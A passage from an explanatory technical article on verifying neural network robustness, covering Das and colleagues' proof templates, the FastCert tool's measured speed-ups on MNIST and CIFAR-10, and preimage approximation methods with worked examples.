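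To measure this effect, Das and colleagues counted jointly stable neurons, those that are stable in at least a chosen share of the queries. They tested six training methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset that Fischer and colleagues used. Every network had seven layers of 200 neurons. For each network, they took 100 images and generated 1,000 queries per image, each allowing between 1 and 30 random pixels to take any value.

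Coverage was generally higher in later layers and in networks with certified training, which narrows the ranges of intermediate values. At layer 2 of the MNIST networks, one template covered roughly 80% of the queries after training with TAPS, but less than 60% after training designed to resist patches. Networks with standard or adversarial training had lower coverage in the early layers on MNIST and in all layers on CIFAR-10.

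More jointly stable neurons usually meant higher coverage, but some early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with standard or adversarial training had many jointly stable neurons and still had low coverage. The ranges of stable neurons can also differ too much between queries to fit in one provable box.

Whether many unstable neurons lead to a failed proof also depends on the verifier. Das and colleagues argue that more complex templates can't avoid the problem because building and checking them has to stay fast. But their formula divides the building time by the number of queries. With 75,000 queries per image, as in their main experiment, a template that takes 1,000 times as long to build as one ordinary verification adds only about 1.3% to the total time. A slower, more precise verifier might therefore be worthwhile for proving the templates, provided they remain simple boxes.

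### FastCert

Das and colleagues also introduce FastCert, a tool that decides whether to use templates. Before verifying an image, it builds sets of one, two and four templates at each suitable layer and tests them on 200 sample queries. It uses templates at a layer only if their measured coverage is above the break-even point. If no layer qualifies, verification continues without templates.

The main experiment concerns changes to any three pixels of an image. The two tools that generate the queries, Calzone and CoVerD, check larger groups of pixels first, because a proof for a group also covers every set of three pixels within it. The researchers compared FastCert with an earlier policy that always uses one template at each of layers 2 and 3. The table gives the speed-up over verification without templates when Calzone generates the queries and DeepZ verifies them.

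| Network | MNIST, fixed layers | MNIST, FastCert | CIFAR-10, fixed layers | CIFAR-10, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-resistant training, large | 1.91 | 2.10 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Patch-resistant training, medium | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Patch-resistant training, convolutional | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Training for several kinds of change (CURE) | 1.12 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.91 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
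| Standard training | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The choice of layers made a large difference for the adversarially trained MNIST network. The fixed policy covered 0.5% of queries, while FastCert covered 89%.

Over all 48 combinations of network, verifier and query generator, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. Averaging the published results gives speedups over verification without templates of about 1.24 times for FastCert and 1.09 times for the fixed policy. The fixed policy slowed verification in 19 of the 48 combinations, by 10% on average. Where templates couldn't help, FastCert slowed verification by only 1.6%.

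These savings are modest and come from fully connected and convolutional networks far smaller than those in CoVeNN's evaluation. Das and colleagues also use only fast verifiers that don't split a problem into cases. Analysing the last part of a deep network divided to save memory takes much longer, so proving that part once for many input sets could save more, but the experiments don't test this.

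### Working back from the safe outputs

A template is one box inside the preimage of G under N2, the set {z : N2(z) ∈ G}. Any assumption must lie within this preimage to be usable, so the preimage itself is the loosest usable assumption.

For property A, the preimage contains every point with z1 < 1.2, so CoVeNN could leave z2 unconstrained. For property B, the preimage contains the points with z2 < z1 + 0.5, which excludes the corner (0, 0.8) of the exact box.

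Calculating the exact preimage of a neural network is intractable, so researchers approximate it from inside or outside. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) explains how linear relaxation gives both approximations. If the output is safe whenever f(z) ≥ 0, the relaxation provides two linear formulas that hold over a chosen box of z values:

a·z + b ≤ f(z) ≤ c·z + d

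Every z in the box with a·z + b ≥ 0 is safe, so these points form an under-approximation, a set inside the preimage. Every safe z in the box satisfies c·z + d ≥ 0, so the points in the box that satisfy this inequality form an over-approximation, a set that contains all the safe points in the box.

For example, let f(z) = 1 − ReLU(z − 0.5) for z between 0 and 2. The output is safe when f(z) ≥ 0, which holds when z is at most 1.5. The upper line for the ReLU gives f(z) ≥ 1 − 0.75z, so an upper limit of 1.33 on z is tight enough to prove safety. The lower line with slope 1 gives f(z) ≤ 1.5 − z, so any limit above 1.5 is too loose. These two bounds leave the limits between 1.33 and 1.5 undecided. Splitting the range at z = 1 settles them, because f(z) is at least 0.5 on the left, and on the right the neuron is always on, so f(z) = 1.5 − z exactly.

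The method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) returns an under-approximation made of several disjoint polytopes. It is an anytime algorithm, so it can stop early and still give a valid result. *PREMAP* (2024) covers both under- and over-approximations, with the goal of maximizing the volume of the under-approximation.

These methods describe sets of network inputs, for instance to calculate the proportion that satisfy a property. To apply them at a cut, we can treat the second part as the network and use the outer bounds as its input box. Volume would then be a poor measure of success, because a large safe region is no use if it leaves out values the first part produces.

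An under-approximation can also show how to divide the available slack between neurons. In the earlier example with three cut neurons, the output is at least 3 − 2z1 − 0.1z2 + z3. If z1 and z2 have upper limits u1 and u2, and z3 has lower limit l3, the proof succeeds when

2u1 + 0.1u2 − l3 < 3

Raising u1 by 0.1 uses as much slack as raising u2 by 2. A compositional method could choose the combination of limits that is easiest to prove for the first part and give those limits to the verifier as candidates. For property A, it could propose z1 ≤ 1.19 immediately.
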